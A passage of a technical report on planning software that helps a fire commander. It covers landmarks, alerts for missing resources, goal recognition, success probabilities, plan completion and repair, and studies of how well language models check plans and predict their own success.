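The order of the landmarks in such a list is less reliable than the landmarks themselves. The backward stage also produces guesses about which landmarks must come before others, but the testing stage checks only the landmarks themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues found no way to prove the orderings, and some wrong ones remain. This did little harm in their own work because the planning software used the orderings only as suggestions for what to try next. But a commander who reads the list from top to bottom may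 take it as the required sequence.

### From a missing resource to an alert

Vadlamudi and colleagues generate alerts from landmarks by checking which actions could achieve each one. If no available action can achieve a landmark, the goal can't be reached. If the obstacle is a missing resource, RADAR identifies it and suggests getting it.

Suppose the rescuers are out on another call. "The rescuers are on site" is a landmark, and only *send the rescuers* produces it. That action requires the rescuers to be at Station M, which is false, and nothing in the model can make it true. The commander therefore sees that rescuers are missing before proposing any steps. In one of RADAR's 2016 demonstrations, alerts for big engines and for too few rescuers appeared as soon as the user selected a big fire. For a small fire, the first alert was that the commander would need either big engines or small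 ones, which is a disjunctive landmark. Such a landmark justifies a shortage alert only when every alternative is unavailable. For example, with m2 under repair, m1 can still satisfy "m1 or m2 is on site".

The relaxed test would already have failed in these cases, so landmarks reveal no extra shortages here, but they do identify what is missing. However, every fact is by definition a landmark in a problem with no solution, because there are no plans to contradict it. With the rescuers away, the testing stage would accept even "a1 is on site" as a landmark, because the goal is unreachable with or without the actions that produce that fact. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the definition makes sense only for solvable problems. A planner that tests landmarks this way should therefore start from a state in which it has filled in the missing resources. Otherwise, it may send the commander to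 find things the plan doesn't need.

### The smallest change that restores the goal

When several resources are missing, the commander needs to know which of them would be enough to make a plan possible. Grover and colleagues have RADAR construct a hypothetical starting state with every resource available, then search for the smallest set of changes to the current state that makes a plan possible again. These changes are close to what Göbelbecker and colleagues called "excuses" in 2010, meaning changes to the starting state that would have allowed a plan.

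Take a bad night on which a1 and m2 are both under repair, the rescuers are away, and only m1 is at its station. The fully stocked state differs from this one by three facts. No single change is enough, because the goal needs the rescuers and a second engine. Of the three possible pairs, two work:

| Resources restored | Can the goal be reached? | Steps in the shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| a1 and m2 | no: the rescuers are missing | none |
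| a1 and the rescuers | yes | 7 |
| m2 and the rescuers | yes | 6 |

The two working pairs tie, since each changes two facts. "Smallest" means changing the fewest facts, regardless of how hard they are to change. Borrowing one engine from a neighbouring town may take an hour, while recalling two crews from a training exercise takes ten minutes, yet borrowing the engine would count as the smaller change. A planner could attach a weight to each change, but someone would have to estimate the weights.

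The search can also become slow. Three missing resources give eight combinations, but twenty give more than a million, and confirming that a combination works requires finding a real plan. Using only the relaxed test would be faster, but it could recommend a change that doesn't help. For example, if a1 has to be in two places, the relaxed test doesn't detect the problem.

### Language models as plan checkers

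Apart from programming bugs, a validator cannot err relative to its model, because it applies fixed rules to the plan and the model. But somebody has to write the model in a language the validator accepts. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) set out to use VAL but had to give it up because VAL didn't support the PDDL features that the test problems needed. A language model can read a plan and a set of rules in plain English, which makes it an attractive checker where nobody has written a formal model, but it is hard to know when its answer is right.

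Early studies found that language models approved many faulty plans, including their own. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got better results by having the model imitate a validator. Their prompt lists every action's conditions and effects and instructs the model to check the plan one action at a time. The model then revises its plan until it finds no more faults or runs out of rounds. This raised the share of correct plans by Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3% on block-stacking problems, and from 18.9% to 32.8% on a harder set of delivery problems. When the model took a majority vote over five checks of each block-stacking plan, it did almost as well as with feedback from the validator VAL. These figures show how many final plans VAL judged correct, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the model checks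 plans. The models date from October 2024.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested each check separately with 130 questions. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning step by step, got 93.1% of the validation questions right. It scored 56.9% on reachability of facts, 53.8% on landmarks and 6.9% on reachability of actions. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the skills that validation draws on but did little for the others.

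The gap matches a difference between the two checks, since validating a plan means following one path, while checking reachability means accounting for everything that could happen. When Huang and colleagues gave the model a complete list of reachable facts, its reachability score rose to 70.0%. When they had it write a program to produce the list, the score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the programs described the problem incorrectly. Whenever the program's list was correct, so was the final answer. They tested no proprietary models, and the strongest of those may do better.

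Language models can also fail to recognise that a goal is impossible. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 40 solvable tasks and ten unsolvable ones, and told them how to declare a task unsolvable. Across all prompting methods, the models recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%) and wrongly called a solvable task impossible in one of 1,440. At these rates, a commander who relied on such a model for warnings would get almost no false alarms, but would get no warning for about nine in ten impossible goals.

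Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tried a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each action before it took effect. Actions with unmet conditions ended 66% of the attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic identified none of the unsolvable tasks, and its rejections used up so many turns that 15% of attempts at solvable tasks ran out of turns, compared with 0.6% without it. It had access only to the same history as the model it was reviewing and could not inspect the state directly. The researchers conclude that a sound validator should check the actions instead.

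They chose models without built-in long reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models plan far better. In the benchmark of Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, more than the best conventional planner, and some of the leading models' plans ran to hundreds of steps. A model that can write such a plan must be good at tracking conditions. Corrêa and colleagues still checked every plan with VAL and discarded those that failed, because a model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid. They measured how often models find plans, so their results don't show how well the same models would recognise that a task has no plan.

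Some researchers combine the two by having the language model write the formal description and leaving the verification to conventional software. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 judged plans this way with 95.89% accuracy, compared with about 52% for GPT-4o. The remaining weakness is the translation, since some of GPT-5's descriptions passed verification without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. A fire commander would face the same risk if a language model turned "send an engine from M" into an action but left out the notification. The validator would accept the plan even though m1 would still be at its station.

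## Estimating how likely a partial plan is to reach the goal

Once a plan passes validation and its goal is still reachable, a commander may want to know how likely the plan is to succeed. Planning software can compute two different probabilities that people describe as how "likely" the goal is. RADAR computes the probability that the commander is aiming at a particular goal, given the steps so far. Reliability, however, depends on the probability that the steps will achieve the goal when crews carry them out.

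### Inferring the goal from the steps

Plan recognition means working out someone's goal from some of their actions. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner showed that an ordinary planner can do this without a library of known plans. RADAR uses their method to score a goal based on the executed and proposed steps.

Let *O* be the commander's steps so far and *G* a goal the commander might have. Bayes' rule gives

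*P*(*G* | *O*) ∝ *P*(*O* | *G*) · *P*(*G*)

where *P*(*G*) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen a step. The hard part is *P*(*O* | *G*), the probability that someone pursuing *G* would take these steps. Ramírez and Geffner assume that people favour cheap plans, so that the probability of a plan with cost *c* is proportional to exp(−β*c*). The positive constant β sets how strongly people favour them. Strictly, *P*(*O* | *G*) is then a sum over all plans for *G* that contain the steps, but they keep only the largest term, which belongs to the cheapest such plan. They do the same for plans that don't contain the steps. Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

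*P*(*O* | *G*) / *P*(not *O* | *G*) = exp(−βΔ)

Here Δ is the cost of the best plan that contains the steps minus the cost of the best plan that doesn't. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, *P*(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). For each candidate goal, the planner solves two problems, one where the plan must contain the steps and one where it must not.

Suppose β = 1 and the commander has notified Station A and sent a1. The best plan for the fire that contains these steps has seven steps, and the best without them has six, so Δ = 1 and *P*(*O* | *G*) is about 0.27. A rival goal is to have one engine on site as a precaution. That takes two steps from either station, so Δ = 0 and *P*(*O* | *G*) is 0.5. With equal priors, the probability of the real goal is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.5), or about 0.35.

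Yet in the model, the commander can certainly put out the fire and evacuate the building, because five more steps will do it and every step works. The score is low because using Station A is a slightly odd way to fight this fire but an ordinary way to post one engine.

Other openings show how little the score has to do with progress:

| Commander's steps so far | Δ for the fire | Δ for the precaution | Score for the fire | Further steps needed |
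|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify M | −∞ | 0 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Notify M, send m1 | −1 | 0 | 0.59 | 4 |
| Notify A, send a1 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 5 |
| Notify A, send a1, send m1, extinguish | 1 | 3 | 0.85 | 3 |

In the top row, Δ is minus infinity because every plan for fighting the fire includes notifying Station M, so the notification fits that goal perfectly. Sending m1 brings the goal one step closer and keeps the plan optimal, but the score falls from 0.67 to 0.59 because the commander could have fought the fire with a1 and m2 instead.

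In Ramírez and Geffner's example, a walker on a grid takes a roundabout route to E, one of six possible destinations. The method ranks A, B and C highest until step 3, favours C and D after step 7, and singles out E only after step 11. They note that a goal can rank below a rival even when the steps belong to an optimal plan for that goal, and consider this entirely reasonable because the rival may predict the steps better. This is reasonable for a measure of intent, but a commander who took it for the chance of success would abandon good plans.

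### What the recognition score is good for

Grover and colleagues use the score when there are several ways to reach the goal and the system doesn't know which the commander prefers. They add a possible preference to the goal, score the combination, and decide from the result whether RADAR should suggest steps or fix the plan.

Suppose the commander may want to keep m2 at Station M in case of another call. Every plan that does so must use a1, so the probability of seeing Station A notified and a1 sent, *P*(*O* | *G*), is 1. For the fire goal without this preference, it is still 0.27. With equal priors, the probability that the commander wants to keep m2 at Station M is 1 / 1.27, or 0.79. The planner should then suggest m1 as the second engine, or at least ask, whereas without the preference m1 and m2 would look interchangeable.

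Such a figure depends on several assumptions, including the priors, the value of β and the list of rival goals, which someone has to supply. Changing them can change the score even when the fire stays the same. In RADAR the commander picks the goal from a menu, so a prior of 0.95 for the fire may be fairer than 0.5. Using 0.95 raises the score after the Station A steps from 0.35 to 0.91. Keeping equal priors but raising β from 1 to 2 lowers the score from 0.35 to 0.19.

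Keeping only the optimal plan on each side also distorts the result. Three equally good plans post one engine, and only one of them uses a1, yet the formula gives a1 a probability of one half. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and call their shortcut an order-of-magnitude approximation.

The assumption that people favour low-cost plans matters most here, and it is untested for fire commanders. Vadlamudi and colleagues left the question of whether people deviate from cost-optimal plans to future work. A commander who sends the nearest engine when another plan has fewer steps does deviate, at least by the model's measure of cost. An earlier version of the method, from 2009, was stricter. It kept only goals for which some optimal plan contained the observed steps, so it would have ruled out putting out the fire as a goal as soon as the commander notified Station A.

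The method recognises goals well when people behave roughly as assumed. Ramírez and Geffner tested it on six kinds of problem by generating a plan for a hidden goal and revealing between 10% and 100% of its actions. With exact costs, the hidden goal was among the top-ranked ones at least three quarters of the time, even when only a tenth of the actions were revealed, though it was sometimes tied with several others. Every plan reached its goal, so these tests could measure only how well the method infers intent.

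The exact calculation was slow. With 20 candidate goals, it took 20 to 35 minutes on 2010 computers. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but it failed to identify the hidden goal in about a quarter of cases, even when it was given every action.

A score based on landmarks takes less computation. It is the share of a goal's landmarks that the observed actions include. The fire goal has four action landmarks if *extinguish* counts as a single action. A commander who has notified Station A and sent a1 has completed none of them, so the score is 0, even though the goal is again only five steps away.

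*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren et al., 2026) compared this method with language models given the same domain model, candidate goals and observed actions. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those ranked highest. The landmark method was correct 45% of the time with a tenth of the actions and 99% with all of them. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, went from 47% to 79%. The older GPT-4o scored 44% with a tenth of the actions, 32% with three tenths and 45% with all of them, apparently because it relied on prior knowledge of such problems rather than the additional actions. The open-weight GPT-OSS-20B did best from few actions, at 67%, partly because it named almost five goals at a time. A model like GPT-4o would be poor at inferring a commander's goal from a partial plan, since its guesses would hardly improve as more of the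 plan was filled in.

### The chance that the steps will work

Ramírez and Geffner's formula assumes that actions always have their stated effects. To estimate the chance of success, the planner needs a model in which actions can fail.

Suppose engine a1 is already on site, and the commander still needs a second engine and the rescuers, both from Station M. Each unit sent arrives in time with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and nothing else can go wrong. If the commander sends engine m1 and the rescuers, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the commander also sends engine m2 as a spare, at least one of the two engines arrives in time with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the chance of success rises to 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891.

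The spare has the opposite effect on plan recognition. In a model where engines always arrive, m2 is a wasted step, so Δ for the fire goal rises from 1 to 2 and *P*(*O* | *G*) drops from 0.27 to 0.12. Software that used this probability to measure plan quality would advise against m2, even though m2 makes the plan safer.

The success probability can help the commander decide whether a spare is worth adding, where to add it, and when to send it. Adding more engines after m2 could never raise the probability above 0.9, because most of the remaining risk comes from the rescuers. If m2 would still arrive in time when sent only after m1 has failed, waiting gives the same 0.891 probability, and m2 is sent in only one case out of ten.

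A partial plan has no single probability of success, however, because the undecided steps affect it. With m1 proposed and the rest open, the probability is 0.81 for one completion and 0.891 for another. A planner that shows the commander a probability should also show which completion it is for. The probability also changes as reports come in, rising from 0.81 to 0.9 when the rescuers confirm that they have arrived.

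No plan of this kind is certain to work, so requiring a plan to be "valid" is too strict. *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Least-Commitment Planning* (Kushmerick et al.) instead lets the user set a threshold, and its planner looks for a plan whose probability of success is at least that high. At a threshold of 0.85, the planner would reject the plan with only m1 and accept the one with the spare. Setting the threshold requires a judgement about acceptable risk, which suits the person responsible for the plan.

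Someone also has to supply the 0.9. For a robot that takes apart used products, *From CAD to POMDP* (2025) describes trying to remove each part 30 times, and to undo a screw 30 times, with random errors in position. With such measurements, the planner can report a plan's probability of success. Its advantage over a planner that ignores uncertainty grew as rusted screws became more common.

A success rate estimated from 30 tries has a wide margin of error. If an action succeeds in 27 of them, an exact 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.73 to 0.98. If both of the 0.9s in the fire plan came from samples of that size, the plan's chance of success could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96. Sending m2 would still improve the plan's chances, because a spare that fails independently helps at any failure rate, but the commander could not rely on either the estimate of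 0.81 without m2 or the estimate of 0.891 with it.

Multiplying also assumes that the plan fails if any action fails. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated missions in which each action worked with probability 0.847, the rate measured on the rover. The robot could recover from failures and replan, and all 1,000 missions ended with the goal verified. The typical mission took four planning episodes, and the longest took 25. Halving the success rate raised these figures to 16 and 60, so unreliable actions mainly caused delays. At a fire, however, the commander has little time, and replanning can't make up for an engine that arrives too late.

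### Simulating larger plans

Multiplication works for three vehicles, but an exact calculation may not be feasible for a plan with dozens of steps, where one delay causes others and crews share equipment. A computer can instead simulate the plan many times, choosing at random which actions fail, and count how often the plan reaches the goal.

The number of runs depends on how precise the answer has to be. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. To get within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to make

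*k* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes 738 runs and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. To tell 0.81 from 0.891, a planner needs a margin of about 0.04, which takes 1,153 runs for each plan. The length of the plan doesn't appear in the formula, although longer plans do make each run slower.

Budde and colleagues warn that many simulation tools use statistical shortcuts whose intervals miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows. The textbook formula, for instance, is very inaccurate for probabilities near 0 and 1. If a plan succeeds in all 50 runs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though success were certain. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which in this case puts the chance of success at 0.93 or higher with 95% confidence.

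*SMC-ES* (2026), on computer-generated control policies, states that after enough simulated runs without a failure, the probability of failure is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. Showing that a plan fails at most 5% of the time, with 95% confidence, takes 59 successful runs in a row, because a plan that failed more often would get through all 59 less than 5% of the time. This bound applies only to the simulator, so if the simulator leaves out the closed street, no number of successful runs will reveal it.

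### When the domain model is in doubt

Missing conditions and effects require a different calculation. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, assume that modelers can't complete a domain model but can often mark where it may be wrong. The modelers list conditions that an action might need and effects that it might have, each weighted by its probability (½ by default). With *K* doubtful entries, there are 2ᴷ ways to complete the model, and a plan's robustness is the total probability of the completions in which the plan reaches the goal.

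In their example, a two-step plan depends on three doubtful entries, so there are eight completions. The plan works in six of them, so with equal weights its robustness is 0.75. It fails only when one doubtful condition is real and one doubtful effect is not. If the modeller raises the weight of that condition from 0.5 to 0.9, robustness falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Suppose the fire service isn't sure whether smoke will keep the rescuers out until the fire is extinguished. That is one doubtful condition on *evacuate*, with a weight of ½ and two completions:

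| End of the plan | Works if smoke is no obstacle | Works if the fire must be out first | Robustness | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate, extinguish | yes | no | 0.5 | 6 |
| Extinguish, evacuate | yes | yes | 1 | 6 |
| Evacuate, extinguish, evacuate again | yes | yes | 1 | 7 |

Of the twenty equally short sequences for the original fire plan, twelve have a robustness of 0.5 because they evacuate first. The other eight have a robustness of 1. But a commander with people trapped upstairs will want to try the evacuation at once. The sequence in the bottom row allows that but takes one more step.

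Ordinary validation would reject the bottom row in the smoky case, because the first evacuation fails. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat a failed action as one that changes nothing, so later steps can make up for it. They mention mixed-initiative planning as a setting for one version of the problem, in which the software makes an existing plan more robust within a limit on extra cost.

Repeating the evacuation helps only because the commander puts out the fire in between. Nguyen and colleagues stress that an unknown condition differs from random failure. Their example is a robot whose gripper may have a fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls. Every attempt at a heavy ball fails if the gripper has the fault and succeeds if it doesn't, so retrying doesn't help. If the gripper instead slipped at random, retrying would improve the odds.

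Whether the spare engine is worth sending depends on the same distinction. Suppose m1 and m2 never break down, but there is a 0.1 probability that a railway bridge outside Station M is too low for big engines. The rescuers' van fits under it and arrives in time with probability 0.9, as before. The plan with m1 alone again has a 0.81 chance of success. Adding m2 leaves it at 0.81, because the bridge stops both engines or neither. Sending an engine from a station on another road would help, as would phoning to ask how high the bridge is. Robustness is most useful for this kind of decision because it identifies doubts the commander could settle before giving an order.

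Nguyen and colleagues later proved that computing robustness exactly is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Twenty doubtful entries already produce more than a million completions. When an estimate is enough, sampling completions at random according to their weights avoids this difficulty. By the same bound as before, 738 samples would give an estimate within 0.05 of the true robustness, at 95% confidence.

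The weights are usually based on someone's opinion. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) instead uses examples to generate a weighted set of candidate models, then searches for the plan with the highest probability of success across them. Both approaches assume that the true model is in the set. If the fire needs three engines but no candidate model includes that requirement, a plan that sends two can have a robustness of 1 and still fail.

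### Asking a language model for the odds

A language model will give a probability when asked, without a formal model or measured rates. Recent studies, mostly on computer tasks, have compared such forecasts with results and found the forecasts much too high.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software repairs and then had each model review its proposed solutions. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73% and achieved 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%.

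They also asked for forecasts partway through, which is closer to the situation of a commander with a half-built plan. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell for both successful and failed attempts, and on average slightly further for the successful ones, so the drop was not a sign that an attempt was failing. A commander who stopped work whenever the forecast dropped would have abandoned many sound solutions.

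Telling the models to look for bugs before making a forecast made them less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, it lowered all the forecasts by about the same amount, and rescaling the original forecasts against known results worked far better. Rescaling requires a record of past results, and it can't help a model tell good plans from bad ones.

Smaller models, which an emergency service might run on its own equipment, can overestimate their chances of success by more. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in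 none.

Training can improve these forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model at each step according to

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *c* is the confidence it stated and *Y* is 1 if the whole task later succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance. For a plan with a 0.81 chance of success, stating 0.81 earns 0.846 on average, while claiming certainty earns only 0.81. On simulated household tasks, training with variants of this reward cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rates from 0.42 to below 0.12.

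Most of the improvement came from identifying which tasks were hard. The trained model could often predict from its first step that it would fail a task, but it was much worse at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A commander choosing between two draft plans for the same fire needs the model to make that second distinction.

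## Completing and repairing the commander's plan

To complete the commander's plan, the planner must keep the proposed steps and add the missing ones, but an ordinary planning problem has no way to specify steps that someone has already chosen. RADAR therefore rewrites the problem so that every solution contains those steps. Grover and colleagues call this rewriting pr2plan and took it from Ramírez and Geffner's plan-recognition method.

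### Facts that record progress

The rewriting adds one new fact for each proposed step, here called done₁ to doneₙ, and changes the problem in three places:

- The first proposed step gets done₁ as an extra effect.
- Each later step *i* gets a conditional effect: if doneᵢ₋₁ is true when the step is taken, doneᵢ becomes true.
- The goal now includes doneₙ.

No action makes these facts false, so a plan can reach the new goal only if it contains all the proposed steps in the order proposed. Other steps may come before, between or after them.

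Suppose again that the commander has notified Station A and sent a1, and now proposes to send m1 and extinguish the fire. One of the shortest solutions is:

| Step | Chosen by | Progress fact added |
|---|---|---|
| Notify Station M | planner | none |
| Send m1 | commander | done₁ |
| Extinguish | commander | done₂ |
| Send the rescuers | planner | none |
| Evacuate | planner | none |

The planner's three steps become the suggestion. Without done₂ in the goal, the planner could just as well have sent m2. The order also matters. If a plan sends m2, extinguishes the fire and then sends m1, done₁ is still false when the plan extinguishes the fire, so done₂ never becomes true.

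The two executed steps need no progress facts, because the planner starts from the state they produced. If the planner treated them as proposed steps and started from the beginning of the incident, it might insert "notify Station M" before "send a1", at a time that has already passed.

A proposal may also contain the same action twice, as in "evacuate, extinguish, evacuate". The planner then gives the second evacuation a different name, so that each has its own progress fact. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) described an earlier version that made a separate copy of every observed action. The later version needs copies only when an action is repeated.

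In iPass, the course-planning tool, a student can enter a specialisation in artificial intelligence and ask the planner to complete the plan. The planner adds the courses, a committee and the dissertation. The screen shows the student's choice in black and the planner's additions in green.

### What a completion leaves open

The solution in the table puts extinguishing the fire before evacuating the building, but three of the six shortest completions put evacuation first. The commander sees whichever completion the planner's tie-breaking selects.

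A commander who wants people out first can insert "evacuate" into the proposal, between "send m1" and "extinguish". But pr2plan treats the proposal as a strict sequence, so m1 must leave before the evacuation. This excludes the plan that empties the building before m1 leaves its station, which the commander may well prefer. *Partial-Order Ambiguous Observations of Fluents and Actions for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Nelson, 2020) extends the rewriting to steps whose order is only partly fixed. The commander could then require only that the evacuation come before the extinguishing, which leaves all three evacuate-first completions available.

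The rewriting also guarantees only that a step appears in the plan, not that it is useful. Suppose the commander proposes just one step at the start of the incident, "notify Station A". One completion uses the notice to send a1. Another notifies Station A but then sends m1 and m2, so the notice is wasted. Both completions have seven steps and include the commander's step. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* and leave a solution to future work. They add that a user may want a step for reasons the goal doesn't include. For example, a commander might notify Station A to have a1 standing by.

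### The price of one choice

To find out what a proposed step costs, the planner solves the problem twice, once with the step required and once without that requirement:

Δ = cost of the best plan that contains the step − cost of the best plan

This difference is never negative, because the second search may also use the step. (The Δ in the plan-recognition score can be negative, because there the second plan must leave the observed steps out.)

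At the start of the incident, requiring the plan to notify Station A adds 1 to its total, and so does requiring it to send a1. Requiring both still adds only 1, because every plan that sends a1 includes the notification. The increases for single steps therefore can't be summed to get the increase for several steps together.

Showing the commander a step's added cost is most useful while the step is still a proposal, because showing it after the order has gone out won't recover the loss. The figure includes only what the model counts as cost. A spare engine adds 1 to the plan's cost even though it makes the plan safer, so displaying that increase as an error would be wrong. When a user's alternative costs more than the suggested plan, *RADAR-X* shows the difference and lets the user choose the alternative anyway.

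Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 151 compared the plan with an alternative. Participants most often asked why the plan used a certain action at all (75 questions). In another 35 questions, they asked why it used one action instead of another. To answer, the researchers' software adds the alternative as a constraint, plans again and shows the two plans side by side with their costs.

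Comparing plans with and without a particular step can mislead if the planner doesn't find the best plan in each case. When Krarup and colleagues added randomly generated constraints to difficult problems, many of the new plans were better than the originals. In one case, requiring a different action shortened a plan of about 256 time units by 85. A constraint only rules plans out, so those original plans can't have been the best available. Similarly, a good step may seem to make a plan much worse because the planner completed the plan poorly. Unless the planner has proved both plans optimal, it should present the difference between them as an estimate.

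### When no plan keeps every step

Some proposals cannot be completed. In that case, iPass reports that the student's chosen courses cannot lead to a valid plan of study. RADAR-X also helps the user decide what to drop from the proposal.

In a demonstration, a fire chief facing a small fire proposes four steps: send small engines, send big engines, post on social media and address the media. In the planner's model, sending the small engines rules out sending the big ones afterwards, and posting on social media rules out addressing the media, so no plan can include all four steps.

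RADAR-X can look for the plan that keeps as much of the proposal as possible. It gives each proposed step a "discard" action, which has no conditions and marks the step as dealt with, but carries a much higher penalty than the step itself. The solution with the lowest total penalty therefore discards as few steps as possible. In the demonstration, RADAR-X kept the small engines and the media address.

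The penalty for discarding one of the commander's steps has to be high. In this report's fire problem, a penalty of half a step would lead the planner to discard "notify Station A", even though nothing prevents the commander from notifying the station, because discarding it gives a total of 6.5 and keeping it gives 7.

Even with a high penalty, the method counts steps without weighing their importance. The chief might care most about the big engines and the social media post, the two steps it dropped. RADAR-X therefore has two other modes that leave the decision to the user. One shows each set of conflicting steps, and the user removes a step from each set. The other lists the largest combinations of steps that still work, and the user picks one. This example has two conflicts and four such combinations. With ten separate pairs in conflict, the user would make ten small choices in the first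 mode or pick from 1,024 combinations in the second.

Finding these sets is slow because the planner searches through subsets of the proposal. The number of subsets grows from 16 for a four-step proposal to more than a million for a twenty-step one. Both modes took about 30 seconds on the demonstration's proposal, and eight or nine seconds on one with a single conflict. The developers consider this delay acceptable in mission planning, where people usually deliberate before deciding. It is a long wait at a fire, though, and a longer proposal could take far more time.

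The closest plan is still a sensible first answer if the commander can see what is missing from it. RADAR-X marks the steps it kept in green and those it discarded in red, and the commander can restore a discarded step with a click. In every mode, only proposed steps can be removed, because crews are already carrying out the executed ones.

Conflicts can also arise between wishes about the plan as a whole. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) presents a web-based tool that shows which goals and preferences exclude each other. In the fire problem, a commander might want to keep m2 in reserve and leave Station A undisturbed. Every plan that keeps m2 in reserve needs a1, so the commander cannot have both. A small, preliminary user study of the tool had encouraging results.

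### How hard it is to change a plan

A commander might ask the planner to replace m2 with a1 in the six-step plan. If the planner makes only that change, the plan fails because Station A has no notice. *Help me make a dinner!* (Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example in which a cook asks to replace a cream sauce with one based on stock. Making fresh stock would delay the meal past its deadline, so the planner should suggest buying the stock instead.

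A plan may have several possible repairs. Behnke and colleagues contrast the repair closest to the old plan with the one easiest to carry out. A similar plan leaves the user less to remember, but the user may have wanted an easier one. They think the choice depends partly on the user and that nobody can settle it in advance.

The amount of computation depends on how much else the planner may change. *Change the Plan* (Behnke, Höller and colleagues, 2016) compares classical planning, used in the fire problem, with hierarchical planning, in which a plan must also fit task templates like PASSAT's.

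| What the planner may do | Classical planning | Hierarchical planning |
|---|---|---|
| Only add, remove, replace or reorder a step as requested | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Put two actions in a given order and change anything else | PSPACE-complete | semi-decidable |

In classical planning, making a requested change and nothing else is easy because the planner only has to make the change and validate the result. To add a step to a six-step plan, for example, it can try all seven positions. If it may also change the rest of the plan, the problem is as hard as planning from scratch.

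In hierarchical planning, even an exact change can be hard. After adding, removing or replacing a step, the planner must check that the new plan could still have come from the templates, and every known method for this takes exponential time in the worst case. A planning problem is "semi-decidable" if a program can find a suitable plan when one exists but may run forever when none does. The 2016 paper therefore recommends switching to an easier version of the problem after a certain time.

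One such version limits the planner to *k* changes, which also keeps the new plan recognisable. This makes the problem decidable, though still very hard in the worst case (NEXPTIME-complete). Most of the difficulty comes from large *k*. Behnke and colleagues suggest that a limit of about ten might be manageable in practice, but they did not test this.

Experiments on classical planning with durations are more encouraging than the worst case. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems from 12 original ones. For each original problem, the median extra planning time was under four seconds. The planner failed to solve 86 of the 840 within the limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Requests to leave out an action failed most often, in 30 of 120 cases. Some of those actions may have been necessary, although the planner couldn't prove it. In the fire problem, every plan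 must notify Station M, and the list of landmarks shows this without a full search.

A commander may also add constraints one at a time. In another experiment, the planner could still solve 20 of 30 problems within five minutes with 12 constraints added, but one problem became too hard after only two.

### Offering several plans

When a user asks for an alternative, RADAR offers a single optimal plan. Grover and colleagues recognise that this may not be what the user wants and have considered offering several. The planner doesn't know everything the commander cares about, so the plan it rates best may be a poor choice for the commander. Ghasemi, Scope Crafts and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Plans are Better than One*, make the same argument for problems with uncertain outcomes, and look for a small set of different plans that are all nearly optimal by the measure the planner has.

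Listing the cheapest plans is not enough. At the start of the fire, the twenty cheapest plans are the twenty orders of the same six steps, so a plan that uses a1 could appear no higher than twenty-first. A more useful list might have three entries:

| Plan | Steps | Possible reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Send m1 and m2, evacuate first | 6 | people are trapped upstairs |
| Send m1 and m2, extinguish first | 6 | smoke may keep the rescuers out |
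| Send a1 and m1 | 7 | m2 stays free for another call |

To build such a list, the planner needs a way to measure how different two plans are. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) proposes comparing the plans' actions, the states they pass through, or their causal links (records of which action supplies a fact that another action needs). The first two plans in the table have the same actions and causal links, so only comparing their states can tell them apart. The third plan differs from both on all three measures.

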